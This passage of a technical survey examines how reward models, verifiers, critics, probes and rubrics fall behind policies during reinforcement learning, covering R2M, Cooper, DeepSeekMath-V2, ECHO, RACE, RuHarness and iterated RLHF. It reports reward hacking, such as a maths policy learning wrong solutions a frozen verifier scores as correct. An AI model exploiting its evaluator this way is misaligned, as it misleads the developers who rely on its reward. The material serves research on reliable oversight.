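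The gain from R2M is large, and the noise run suggests that the content of the hidden states matters. But about half of the dialogue gain may come from simply spreading the scores apart. When Huang and colleagues removed the preference pairs and kept only the loss that does this, the win rate was still 31.5%. That loss widens existing differences between scores without using labels for which answer is better.

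### What the ablations leave open

The untrained module never learned to read the policy's hidden states, and Huang and colleagues conclude that its effect was much the same as injecting noise. The 24.4% therefore doesn't measure the harm from letting a module that reads hidden states fall behind its policy. To measure that, they would have had to train the module, freeze it partway through the run and let the policy continue training.

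There is some evidence that the states did change. Huang and colleagues passed the same text through the LLaMA policy at four points in training and found clearly different hidden states. They did not report how this affected a fixed reader's scores, and the rotation example shows why the damage can't be inferred from the change in states alone.

*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) describes a suitable test for image generators that score their own pictures. It uses 300 prompts, each paired with one image that satisfies it and one that does not. The set stays the same at every checkpoint and never supplies a training reward. A frozen evaluator should therefore rank the images the same way each time. If an evaluator that shares weights with the generator gets worse at ranking them, the evaluator must have changed. The same test on R2M would need a few hundred fixed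 pairs of answers, scored by a module frozen at an earlier step.

R2M's ablations also lack a run in which the module reads a frozen copy of the policy. That copy would provide the same kind of information from a second language model, but without updates. If this run matched the 34.5%, the benefit would come from using a second language model to process the text, not from tracking the policy as it changes.

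The paper's theorem does not fill this gap. It bounds the reward model's error by C + L·ΔD when the model doesn't read the policy's states, and by √(1 − γ)·C + L·ΔD when it does. C and L are constants, ΔD measures how far the policy's answers have shifted, and γ measures how closely the combined features match ideal ones. The second bound is smaller whenever γ is above zero. But both bounds only limit how large the error could be, and the term for distribution shift, L·ΔD, is the same in both.

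R2M is also limited by its labels, which come from its own scores. In the earlier proof example, a reward model gave sound and flawed proofs the same score of 0.9. The policy's hidden states separate the two, so R2M would have the missing feature, but the tied scores don't indicate which proof to prefer. R2M might still learn this indirectly if the reward model can recognise soundness in easy proofs. The attention module could then learn which hidden states go with soundness and apply this to harder proofs. The rise in preference accuracy is consistent with that, though Huang and colleagues did not test it.

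Training a reward model on its own scores can also make it worse. On summarisation, updating the scoring head alone lowered the win rate from 75.3% to 66.9%, even though the paper's discussion describes this method as better than a frozen reward model. Extra training on existing preference pairs before reinforcement learning similarly lowered it to 67.3%. This reward model may have been easy to damage. R2M's 81.6% is more impressive given these drops, and it suggests that the policy's states supplied information the scoring head could not get from the text vector alone.

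### Old classifiers on new checkpoints

Researchers have measured staleness more directly by fitting a probe to one checkpoint and applying it unchanged to a later one. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts some property of a text from a network's activations. Researchers usually measure its performance with AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

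*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) is the closest match to the rotation example. It trained a 3-billion-parameter model to say whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. The answer "derivable" earned some reward even without a valid proof, and in some runs the policy ended up giving that answer almost every time. A linear probe fitted before this training still separated the derivable statements from the others, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But the average scores of both groups had moved to the same side of the probe's original cutoff. The ranking therefore stayed accurate despite a drastic change in behaviour, while the original cutoff no longer separated the groups, as in the 30° row of the table. The frozen maths critic discussed earlier also had its threshold fail before its ranking, although in that case the policy's answers had changed too.

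Larger models show the same stability in ranking. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The training prompts included pairs such as a question about killing a Python process and one about killing a person, so that alarming words alone would not identify the harmful requests. Tsatsos then applied each probe to two models trained further from the same base: a chat model, and a reasoning model fine-tuned on text from DeepSeek-R1.

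The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC, which started at about 0.9, fell by at most 0.011 and rose by at most 0.027. In the two-dimensional example, rotation by an angle θ leaves a fraction cos θ of the gap between the classes. By that formula, a probe should keep 82% to 86% of the available separation for the reasoning models. The probes kept 88% to 98%.

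The angle of rotation, used as a measure of drift, turned out to be a poor guide to whether a probe still worked, probably because real activations have thousands of dimensions. A linear probe computes w·x + b, so it responds only to movement along its weight vector w. Training can shift the activations a long way in other directions without changing the score.

Cutoffs were again less reliable. On a second set of prompts, the original probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and 38% to 68% when applied to the reasoning models. Yet their AUROC on this set rose in two of the four families and fell by at most 0.015 in the others.

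Tsatsos did not test reinforcement learning, because the available checkpoints had barely moved from their base models. The cosine similarity between a prompt's activations before and after training was at least 0.9998, where 1 means the same direction. By contrast, Nabi (2026) reports in *Beyond Fixed Directions* that GRPO training rotated the direction separating reasoning problems from factual questions in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The new direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.453 with the old one, an angle of about 63°. A new probe still separated the two groups perfectly.

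These results are hard to compare. Nabi used a public checkpoint that someone else had trained, so steps other than reinforcement learning may have contributed to the rotation. The perfect score is less impressive because a classifier that used only the words of the questions reached 0.99. Nabi also fitted a new probe to the trained model, so the experiment shows that the information was still there, but not whether an old probe could find it. Still, the two studies make it unsafe to assume that reinforcement learning always moves activations a little, or always a lot.

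Where a probe reads the text may matter as much as how long the policy has trained. *Represented but misread* (2026) moved probes for a text's authorship between base models and their post-trained versions. At positions within the text, the probes lost at most 0.15 d′ on average at every depth, where d′ is the distance between the average scores of two classes in units of their spread. They lost more at the position where the model was forming its answer, though their average d′ there was still as high as 2 in the upper layers of some models. In one case it was almost zero. R2M attends to every token of the prompt and answer, so it could rely on either kind of position.

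A probe's design also affects how well it keeps working as the model changes. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tested probes that predict a model's benchmark performance during pretraining. One type, fitted at step 200,000, still had an AUROC of about 0.75 at the final checkpoint. Another fell from 0.67 to 0.56, close to chance, on later checkpoints. Both faced the same kind of change in the underlying model, so the amount of drift alone cannot explain the difference.

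These probes only observed the training. A probe that supplies a reward puts pressure on the policy. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied the effects of this pressure in models with up to 32 billion parameters. The original probe remained largely reliable as long as training used its score only as a number, with no gradients passing back through the activations used to compute it. When it did lose accuracy, a new linear probe on the trained model recovered the concept in most settings.

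### Scoring with a frozen copy

Developers can rule out representation drift by running the probe on a frozen copy of the starting policy. The copy reads the current policy's output, and the probe scores the copy's activations. The copy is then a fixed encoder φ and the probe is the head g, so together they form an ordinary frozen reward model that reads text. This model is still vulnerable to distribution shift and missing distinctions.

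Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used this arrangement to reduce invented facts in answers from Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model. One set of probes flagged doubtful claims. The policy then decided whether to keep, retract or correct each one, and a second set of probes scored the retractions and corrections. The team trained both sets on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, then used the second set's scores in place of Gemini's to train the policy. They estimated that computing rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with $344,000 using Gemini with web search.

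The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Most of this reduction came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing and from choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Without these steps, the trained policy made 10% fewer false claims than the original. Its answers still contained about 63 factual claims each, so the improvement did not come from saying less.

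After 360 steps of training, Prasad and colleagues used the reward probes to choose among 32 attempts, running them on the trained policy's own activations instead of the frozen copy's, and success rates were essentially the same. R2M lacks this experiment, in which an already trained reader is applied to a later policy. The result comes from a single run, and choosing the best attempt tests only the ranking, so the scores could all have shifted together. Still, it suggests that 360 steps of reinforcement learning against the probes did them little harm.

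Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, used a frozen copy for a different purpose. They trained a model to write programming puzzles of the right difficulty for another model, the solver. A puzzle counted as useful if the solver got it right in one, two or three of eight attempts. Running the solver on every new puzzle would have been slow, so they labelled one batch in advance and fitted a probe to predict the labels. The probe's balanced accuracy was only 65%, where guessing gives 50%. Training the puzzle writer against the probe still raised the share of useful puzzles from 10.1% to 20.0%, as measured with the real solver. Training with rewards from the solver raised the share to only 14.0% and took more than twice as many attempts.

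The trained model also wrote far less varied puzzles, with about 74% on sorting and ordering, up from 32%. The labels recorded only difficulty, so even a perfect probe would not have penalised this loss of variety. Wolf and colleagues suggest a further cause, that a fixed probe becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the puzzles used to train the probe. That would be distribution shift, which a frozen copy does not prevent.

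The same probe and frozen copy also worked when Wolf and colleagues replaced the puzzle writer with Mistral 7B, a model from another company. Its share of useful puzzles rose from 5.2% to 9.6%. The probe could still work because it scored the frozen copy's activations as the copy processed Mistral's puzzles. It would have had no reason to work on Mistral's own activations, since it was fitted to those of an unrelated model. For the same reason, the frozen model need not be a copy of the policy. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gets its rewards from a frozen judge model through a linear probe trained on 3,766 labels, which cost about $2.43.

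R2M is based on the assumption that a reward model benefits from following the policy's current states. Fel and colleagues found the opposite when they trained models to avoid harmful answers. At the same level of usefulness, policies trained with a fixed direction in a frozen copy's activations were less harmful than those trained with the continuously updated probes they tried. Their task and probes differ from R2M's, so both results can be right. Reading the current policy's activations should help most when they contain a distinction that the frozen copy's do not.

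Tsatsos's experiment gives a rough idea of how much a frozen copy might miss. In all eight cases, probes trained on the later models' own activations scored higher than the original probes had on the base models, but only by 0.003 to 0.052 AUROC. The base models could already recognise most harmful requests, which left little to gain. Reading a policy's current states might help much more if the policy had learned a new kind of mathematics during training, but none of these experiments tested such a policy.

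## Fixed verifiers, critics and rubrics in reasoning and agent training

Policies that train on competition mathematics or on long tasks with tools gain new abilities, so they are a better test of whether a policy can outgrow its evaluator. The evaluators in this kind of training are usually language models that take text as input, so representation drift cannot affect them. A verifier checks whether an answer or a proof is right, and a judge scores an answer against a rubric. A critic, in this section, writes advice about an attempt (unlike the critic in PPO, which predicts reward). Rubrics can also fail in their own way, because a list of criteria stops being useful once every answer meets all of them, even if the judge interprets each criterion correctly and the answers look ordinary.

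### Updating a maths reward model while the policy trains

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on 10,000 maths problems, using a reward model of the same size called VerifyRM. VerifyRM receives the problem, a reference answer and the policy's solution, and estimates how likely the solution is to be correct. With VerifyRM frozen, the policy's accuracy on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 maths problems, reached about 58% and then fell below 52% near step 120. Over the same steps, the training reward rose almost to 1, because the policy had found wrong solutions that VerifyRM scored as almost certainly right.

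In the final results, this policy scored 29.7% on MATH500 and averaged 29.2% on five benchmarks, compared with about 55% before any training. (The paper gives the average as 38.91%, which does not match the five scores in its table.) A 1-billion-parameter Llama policy also collapsed, from 38.5% to 24.8%.

The paper's method, Cooper, updates VerifyRM at every training step. With these updates, the training reward stayed near 0.5, and the final policy scored 58.1% on MATH500 and 58.0% on average.

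The updates need labels from a source other than VerifyRM, which would have marked the exploiting solutions as correct. Hong and colleagues used Math-Verify, a program that extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with the reference. On a test set of 1,098 solutions, its acceptances were reliable, with 345 of 360 correct. But it was wrong in more than a quarter of its rejections (204 of 738), often because it could not parse the format of a correct answer.

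For each problem, Cooper picks one of the policy's current solutions that Math-Verify accepts and uses it as the good example. A language model makes the bad example by rewriting that solution to end in a wrong answer, and Math-Verify confirms that the new answer does not match the reference. Cooper then trains VerifyRM to score the good example above the bad one. Cooper skips problems for which the policy has no accepted solution.

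VerifyRM's input included the correct answer, so it did not lack the relevant fact. The updates prevented the collapse but barely changed its accuracy on a benchmark of ordinary solutions, which was 89.4% before the updates and stayed around 89.7% during them. The weakness must have been in judging solutions unlike those in the benchmark, which points to distribution shift. Developers who watched only the benchmark would have seen almost no difference between the reward model that failed and the one that did not.

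It is less clear why the updates worked, because the bad examples were altered correct solutions, not the policy's own exploits. The updates may have made VerifyRM rely more on the final answer. Or they may have worked just because VerifyRM kept changing, so that no exploit earned high scores for long. A run that updated VerifyRM only on solutions from the starting policy would help separate these explanations.

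The practical gain was also small, since a policy rewarded directly by Math-Verify averaged 57.5%, half a point below Cooper. When a program can already check the answers, updating a learned reward model mostly prevents damage that the developers could have avoided by using the program instead.

*Reward Engine* (2026) takes the opposite approach for agents that use tools. It describes testing a reward against counterexamples before use, checking each repair against all earlier cases, and then freezing the reward during use. This should catch weaknesses that someone can anticipate, but VerifyRM's weakness appeared only after the policy had trained against it for more than a hundred steps.

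### Labels for proofs that no program can check

A proof written in ordinary language has no final answer for a program to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians give proofs a score of 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they had fatal flaws. They then trained a verifier to list any problems it found in a proof before predicting the score.

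This still let the verifier give a flawed proof the right score while reporting a flaw that was not there. The researchers therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the reported problems were real, and added its rating to the verifier's reward. The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's proof scores stayed as accurate as before.

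The verifier then supplied the reward for a proof generator. As the generator improved, it wrote proofs with errors that the verifier could miss on a single reading. Mathematicians take longer to label proofs as the errors become subtler, so Shao and colleagues instead had the verifier read each new proof many times and the meta-verifier check every reported problem. The lowest score from these readings became the proof's label if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the readings that gave it. If no reported problem held up, the label was 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks.

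A simple calculation shows what repeated reading can do. If the verifier notices a flaw in a fraction p of its readings, and the readings are independent, the chance that at least one of n readings finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.1 and n = 64, this is 99.9%. By the same formula, a verifier that reports a nonexistent flaw in 5% of its readings would flag 96% of sound proofs at least once in 64 readings, so the method depends heavily on the meta-verifier.

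If p is zero, however, more readings won't help. The flawed proof gets a label of 1, and the verifier trains on that mistake. Repeated reading can make a distinction reliable only if the verifier already makes it sometimes.

The verifier could still learn new distinctions from the generator. From the second round on, its training started from a checkpoint that combined both models' skills, so the verifier also had access to mathematics the generator had learned. Meta started its reward models from the chat model for a similar reason.

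Although the generator had learned to write harder proofs, it was still worse than its evaluator at judging them. When the researchers asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They then made accurate self-assessment worth 24% of the generator's reward.

The final system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, with human experts grading its best proofs. A generator that had only learned to satisfy its verifier would not have done so well. No run kept the first verifier throughout, so the experiments do not measure how much harm freezing it would have caused. Most likely, the verifier could recognise most of the new errors, but not reliably.

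Experts may disagree about what counts as a flaw in an essay or research report. *Kimi K2* (2025), a report on a model from Moonshot AI, describes training that combines rewards from checkable tasks, such as maths and competition coding, with rewards that the model gives its own answers by applying rubrics. The report does not class writing a research report as a checkable task. The developers use the checkable tasks to keep updating the model's skill as a judge.

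This should help with errors that occur in both kinds of task. For example, if the policy starts to write more confidently, its answers to the maths problems will include confident wrong ones that correct the judge. But the judge cannot learn from maths problems to recognise a quality that matters only in essays, such as whether an argument is original.

### Advice that stops helping

An evaluator can also fall behind when it supplies advice and not the reward. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, tested this with a method called ECHO in four text environments: an online shop (WebShop), a household (ALFWorld), a simulated science laboratory (SciWorld) and a search task (DeepSearch). The agent makes an attempt, and a fixed external scorer gives it a score s between 0 and 1. The critic reads the attempt and the score, then writes eight separate pieces of advice. The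 agent tries again with each one and gets a new score s′, which is its reward. The critic's reward for that piece of advice is

ln((1.1 − s) / (1.1 − s′)).

Under this formula, advice that raises a score from 0.90 to 0.95 earns more than five times as much reward as advice that raises one from 0.10 to 0.15. The formula therefore still rewards the critic for finding small faults when the agent is already doing well.

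With Qwen3-4B as both agent and critic, ECHO averaged 77.85 over the four environments, compared with 70.57 for ordinary GRPO training. The scorer stayed the same, so the improvement did not come from a better definition of success.

Li and colleagues studied how failures changed during training by running agents from early, middle and late training on the same test tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the cause of each failure, and the researchers plotted the descriptions so that similar ones lay close together. In the shop and search tasks, the failures formed compact clusters that moved during training. In the household and laboratory tasks, the failures were more varied and some persisted throughout. The plotting method does not preserve large distances, so the plots are evidence that the failures changed, but they don't show by how much.

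The researchers then repeated the training with the critic frozen.

| Qwen3-4B | GRPO, no critic | Frozen critic | Updated critic (ECHO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| ALFWorld | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| SciWorld | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| DeepSearch | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |
| Average | 70.6 | 69.5 | 77.9 |

The paper reports an average loss of 9.25 points from freezing the critic, but the scores in its table give 8.3. On average, a frozen critic was slightly worse than no critic. It still helped in the search task, but in the laboratory it lowered the score by more than ten points. The researchers suggest that the agent may have followed advice that no longer addressed its mistakes.

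The table alone does not show that the frozen critic's advice became outdated. The critic seems to have been frozen from the start, so it may never have learned to give good advice in these environments. It would be fairer to train the critic for half the run and then freeze it. The training curves are somewhat better evidence. In the shop, the agent with the frozen critic did well early on, then improved more slowly and fell behind, as one would expect if the advice had become less useful.

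In a separate measurement, the updated critic's advice raised the score in the shop by 5.7 points more than simply trying again did early in training, and by 7.3 points more late in training. In the laboratory, this advantage grew from 2.5 to 3.4 points. The agent also became better at using advice. Early on, it fixed about 75% of the problems the critic identified, and later it fixed at least 90%.

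The advice also became more specific, even though the critic's instructions asked for only one or two brief, high-level suggestions. In the shop, the share of general comments fell from 62% to 9%, while the share that identified a precise error or decision rose from 13% to 42%. The pattern was almost the same in the laboratory.

The updated critic started from the same network as the frozen one and learned from the scores alone to give precise advice, so the frozen critic probably did not lack the necessary concepts. More likely, its advice stayed too general for an agent that had already mastered the basics. The later failures were also new to the frozen critic, and the experiment does not separate the effect of unfamiliar failures from that of overly general advice.

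Updating the critic does not correct the scorer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if the scorer is biased, the critic may learn to exploit its quirks and pass them on to the agent.

### When every answer meets the criteria

When a rubric supplies the reward, running out of demanding criteria stops the training altogether. Within each group of answers to a prompt, GRPO gives answer i the advantage

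Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation + ε),

where rᵢ is the answer's reward and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every answer gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

Suppose a rubric for proofs gives a quarter of a point each for stating the claim, defining the symbols, citing the theorems used and reaching the conclusion. Early in training, four proofs might score 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Later, four new proofs might all score 1, even if two of them contain a broken step. Adding a criterion that every step must follow from the previous ones would lower the scores of those two, provided the judge can recognise a broken step. If it cannot, the fault is in the judge and a better rubric will not help.

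Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, train a model to write criteria for its own reasoning. A separate, frozen verifier decides which solutions meet each criterion. A criterion qualifies only if some solutions to the problem meet it and others do not, and if meeting it correlates above 0.2 with reaching the right final answer. The model earns more reward when more of its criteria qualify. The correlation test removes criteria that separate solutions for irrelevant reasons, but it needs an answer key, which open-ended tasks do not have.

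In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to do without one. They first tested an existing method that alternates between training the policy and training the rubric writer on a fixed schedule. Revising the rubrics regularly did not keep them useful. On 100 fixed prompts, all the scores within a group were identical for 27% to 32% of groups up to step 800, and for 44% at step 1,000.

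The paper's method, RACE, first checks whether the rubric is at fault when answers tie, since the answers may be nearly the same. For each group with little spread in its scores, RACE compares the wording and meaning of the answers. If they are alike, it ignores the group. If they differ, it treats the rubric as having failed and saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to train the rubric writer. RACE trains the policy only on groups with a useful spread of scores.

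RACE switches from training the policy to revising rubrics when a running average of the share of groups whose scores are high and close together reaches a threshold, initially 40%. It switches back when the rubric writer's average reward has almost stopped rising, initially defined as a gain of no more than 0.005 from one five-step window to the next. Both thresholds adjust during training to bring policy phases towards about 25 steps and rubric phases towards about 12.

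After 500 policy updates, RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for the fixed-schedule method and 71.0 for unchanging rubrics written by GPT-4.1. When Chen and colleagues kept RACE's sorting of groups but returned to a fixed schedule, the average was again 71.3. The timing of the revisions therefore seems to matter, although the gains are modest.

The revised rubrics contained more exact requirements. For a prompt about the largest area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, an early rubric required the answer, 144, and an appropriate method. A later one specified the substitution y = 24 − x and the formula A = 24x − x². Across 100 prompts, the share of criteria with concrete expected values rose from 10% to 18%. The rubric writer needed no new concepts to make these familiar requirements harder to meet with a vague answer.

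RACE trains its rubric writer to reproduce rankings from rubrics that RACE has just judged uninformative, which is a weakness. The writer earns a reward for scoring a saved pair of answers in the same order as the old rubric did, with full reward once the score gap reaches the old gap or 0.05, whichever is larger. If the old scores were tied, a fixed rule decides which answer counts as better, so the writer learns an arbitrary preference. Near-ties made up only about 5% of the pairs that Chen and colleagues examined, but even in the other pairs, nothing outside the system confirms that the higher-scoring answer was better.

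With RACE, 24.5% of groups overall were still tied, with no clear rise during training. In 95.5% of the tied groups, every answer scored at least 0.8, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the policy had come to satisfy all the criteria. But every answer also scored at least 0.8 in about 75% of all groups, and this was already so around step 50. By these figures, ties were more common in the high-scoring groups (about 31%) than in the rest (4 or 5%), but many of the rubrics were probably too lenient from the start, before the policy had improved much.

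Some of the leniency may come from the judge, a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model that scores an 8-billion-parameter policy. Chen and colleagues tested how well their rubrics helped a judge pick the better answer on two benchmarks. The average scores were 35.0 and 49.2 with the small judge, and 62.2 and 65.7 with GPT-5.4, a much stronger model. GPT-5.4 would probably do better with any rubric, so not all of the difference comes from applying the criteria more accurately. Still, the results suggest that the small judge could not make some of the distinctions the rubrics required, a problem RACE cannot fix by writing harder criteria.

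High accuracy on a fixed benchmark does not guarantee a useful reward either. A conventional reward model in the same study scored 86.4 on the second benchmark, far above every rubric method, but the policy trained with it had the lowest average, at 63.5.

Another way to break ties is to compare answers directly instead of scoring each one against a rubric. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes two methods, Tournament-GRPO and ArenaRL, that turn repeated comparisons within a group into rewards. Comparisons could reveal a difference that the rubric omits. They will not help if the judge cannot detect the difference, and they could do harm, because the judge's preference for a certain style or position would then decide the winner.

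### Criteria that expire while the model stays the same

In all these experiments the policy's weights were changing, so the policy might have been learning concepts that its evaluator lacked. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026, a different team from RACE's developers) removed that possibility with RuHarness, a method that never trains the model. RuHarness instead improves the harness, the software around the model that controls its instructions, tools, memory and stopping rules.

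In each round, the agent attempts a set of tasks, and the same underlying model looks for recurring causes of failure and turns them into criteria. A judge that does not know whether an attempt succeeded then marks each criterion as satisfied, violated or not applicable. One measure of a criterion's usefulness is

P(failure | violated) − P(failure | applicable).

This measure is 0.3 if the failure rate is 40% among all attempts to which a criterion applies and 70% among those that violate it. RuHarness combines this measure with others, such as the share of current failures that the criterion covers, and uses up to ten of the best criteria to propose changes to the harness. It adopts a change only if the agent's score on separate validation tasks rises by more than a set margin.

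The table shows results with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the model, averaged over five kinds of work.

| Version | Tasks used to improve the harness | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 54.6 | 44.2 |
| Improved without criteria | 57.1 | 45.8 |
| Improved with fixed criteria | 56.5 | 44.4 |
| Improved with revised criteria | 62.4 | 53.7 |

Rounds of improvement guided by the initial criteria barely changed the agent's performance on new tasks. The agent did slightly worse with fixed criteria than with none, but that difference is too small to mean much, since some of the test sets had only 36 or 50 tasks. The 9.3-point gap between fixed and revised criteria is more convincing. In the knowledge-work tasks, Chen and colleagues also found that the fixed criteria covered a shrinking share of the agent's failures, while the revised criteria still covered most of them.

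A missing concept cannot easily explain this, because the same model, with the same weights, did the tasks, wrote the criteria and applied them. The early criteria had already fixed the problems they targeted. In the knowledge-work tasks, the agent at first wrote scripts without running them. Once the harness required it to run them, later criteria required it to find the cause of any error, then to check that the output file existed under the right name, and later to confirm that a reference file existed before reading it. The model could have understood any of these instructions in the first round.

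The frozen criteria's only fault was that they directed attention to problems the harness had already fixed. They were still correct, and the agent could not exploit them for reward because the validation score decided which changes to keep. RuHarness sets a criterion aside when violations stay below 5% for three rounds and brings it back if they return to 15%. It can be reused without translation because its meaning has not changed.

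## Retraining the reward model in rounds

RuHarness keeps its criteria useful by revising them as the agent's failures change. Developers can do much the same with a reward model. They sample answers from the current policy, collect new preferences between them, refit the reward model, train the policy against it, and repeat. Researchers call this iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (iterated RLHF). It is the most direct remedy for distribution shift, because each new reward model learns from answers close to those it will score. Whether the evaluator also learns distinctions it lacked depends mostly on where the new labels come from.

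### From video clips to chat models

The loop goes back to the beginnings of preference learning with deep networks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the true reward. (Paul Christiano later co-wrote the ARC report on eliciting latent knowledge.) While the agent acted, a person compared pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and a reward predictor learned from all the comparisons so far. The predictor modelled the chance that a person prefers clip a to clip b as

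1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))),

where r is the total predicted reward over a clip. Only the difference between the two totals matters, so a refit can raise every score by the same amount without changing any preference. This makes raw scores from different rounds hard to compare.

Christiano and colleagues also trained predictors only on comparisons from the start of training, to see whether later comparisons mattered, and these predictors did poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same volley endlessly. Clips from early in training presumably show many lost points and few won ones, so the predictor had learned only part of the game.

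In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic brought the loop to chat models. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) explain in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that Anthropic's reward models were poorly calibrated on high-scoring answers because they had little data on them, and further rounds supplied it. Meta likewise collected the preference data for Llama 2 in successive batches, using answers from its latest chat models.

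### What k rounds should gain

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to predict how much retraining should help. A single run that moves the policy a distance d (the square root of the KL distance) earns a gold score of d(α − β log d). Suppose developers split the same distance into k equal rounds and fit a new reward model before each one. Every round then adds

(d/k)(α − β log(d/k)),

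and the k rounds together earn

d(α − β log d + β log k).

The gain from retraining is therefore βd log k. The α term does not change, so retraining should not reduce the losses that Gao and colleagues attribute to noise in the reward model's features.

In the earlier invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, a single run peaks near d = 20, with a gold score of 5. Splitting that distance into four rounds of 5 raises the score to about 12. The gain from each added split shrinks quickly. Going from one round to two adds 3.5 points, from two to three adds 2.0, and from three to four adds 1.4.

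The derivation assumes that distances add from round to round. They do if each round moves the policy in the same direction, but two moves of 10 in unrelated directions would take the policy only about 14 from the start. The derivation also assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. In effect, each new reward model has to be as good at scoring answers near the current policy as the first was near the starting policy.

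That second assumption is reasonable under pure distribution shift, where only the answers have changed, and the formula's prediction is for that case. If the policy came to depend on distinctions that the reward model's network could not represent, one would expect α to fall or β to rise in later rounds, and retraining would then gain less than βd log k.

The formula cannot hold for every number of rounds, as Gao and colleagues point out. In the invented example, 20 rounds would cover a distance of 1 each, so log(d/k) would be zero and the β term would disappear. With more rounds, the logarithm becomes negative, and the β term, which is meant to describe damage, adds to the score. The formula also implies that if developers run every round to its own peak, ten rounds earn ten times the peak of one, but quality surely cannot keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

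### Four rounds with a gold model

Wolf and colleagues (not the team that trained the puzzle writer) ran the loop for four rounds, using a policy with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 or 160 million. In each round, a gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied preferences between pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. The team then fitted a reward model and trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO, with a very weak KL penalty. They repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

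| Design choice | Options | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest batch, a same-sized sample from all batches, or all batches pooled | Pooling did best |
| Reward model | Latest model, the mean or minimum score of all models so far, or a model with their averaged weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters; at 160 million, using the mean or minimum score came close to pooling the data |
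| Policy at the start of a round | Original policy, the previous round's policy, or a blend of earlier policies | The original policy was the most reliable |

In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL distance passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original kept positive gold scores at similar distances. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but most methods gained little after the third. Some overoptimisation remained in every configuration.

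Wolf and colleagues also compared the distribution of proxy scores with that of gold scores as each policy trained. The mismatch shrank while the policy was approaching the kind of answers in the reward model's training data and grew again once the policy had moved past them, as one would expect from distribution shift. The measure is fairly coarse, though, because two evaluators can give the same distribution of scores and still disagree about individual answers.

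Both fresher data and more data seem to have helped. A reward model fitted only to the latest batch had no more comparisons than the first round's model, yet it prevented the collapse, so freshness must have mattered. Quantity mattered too, because the fourth reward model, fitted to all 4,000 pooled comparisons, did better than one fitted to a sample of 1,000 from the same batches. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, proxies with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance, so the first round's model may simply have had too little data. The study did not include a run with 4,000 comparisons of the original policy's answers, which would have shown how much more data helps on its own.

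Policies that continued from the previous round did much worse. Their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though new reward models were scoring them. Blending earlier policies gave steady improvement on average but did not fix the most overoptimised runs. Wolf and colleagues blame a loss of entropy, meaning the policy's answers had become too uniform. Even an excellent reward model has few differences to score when a policy writes nearly the same answer every time.

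Christiano and colleagues had faced a related problem in their robot tasks, where one policy trained continuously while its reward changed. They adjusted their algorithm's bonus for varied behaviour, because a policy that has stopped exploring cannot respond to a new reward. Continuing from an earlier policy is probably not harmful in itself, since the policy in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments kept improving over three rounds.

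The results do not really test the βd log k formula. Policies that restarted from the original policy covered the whole distance again in every round, so their distances did not accumulate. The distances of the continued policies did accumulate, but those policies collapsed, which makes it hard to believe that α and β stayed constant. The shrinking gains resemble a logarithm, but so would the gains from almost any process that levels off.

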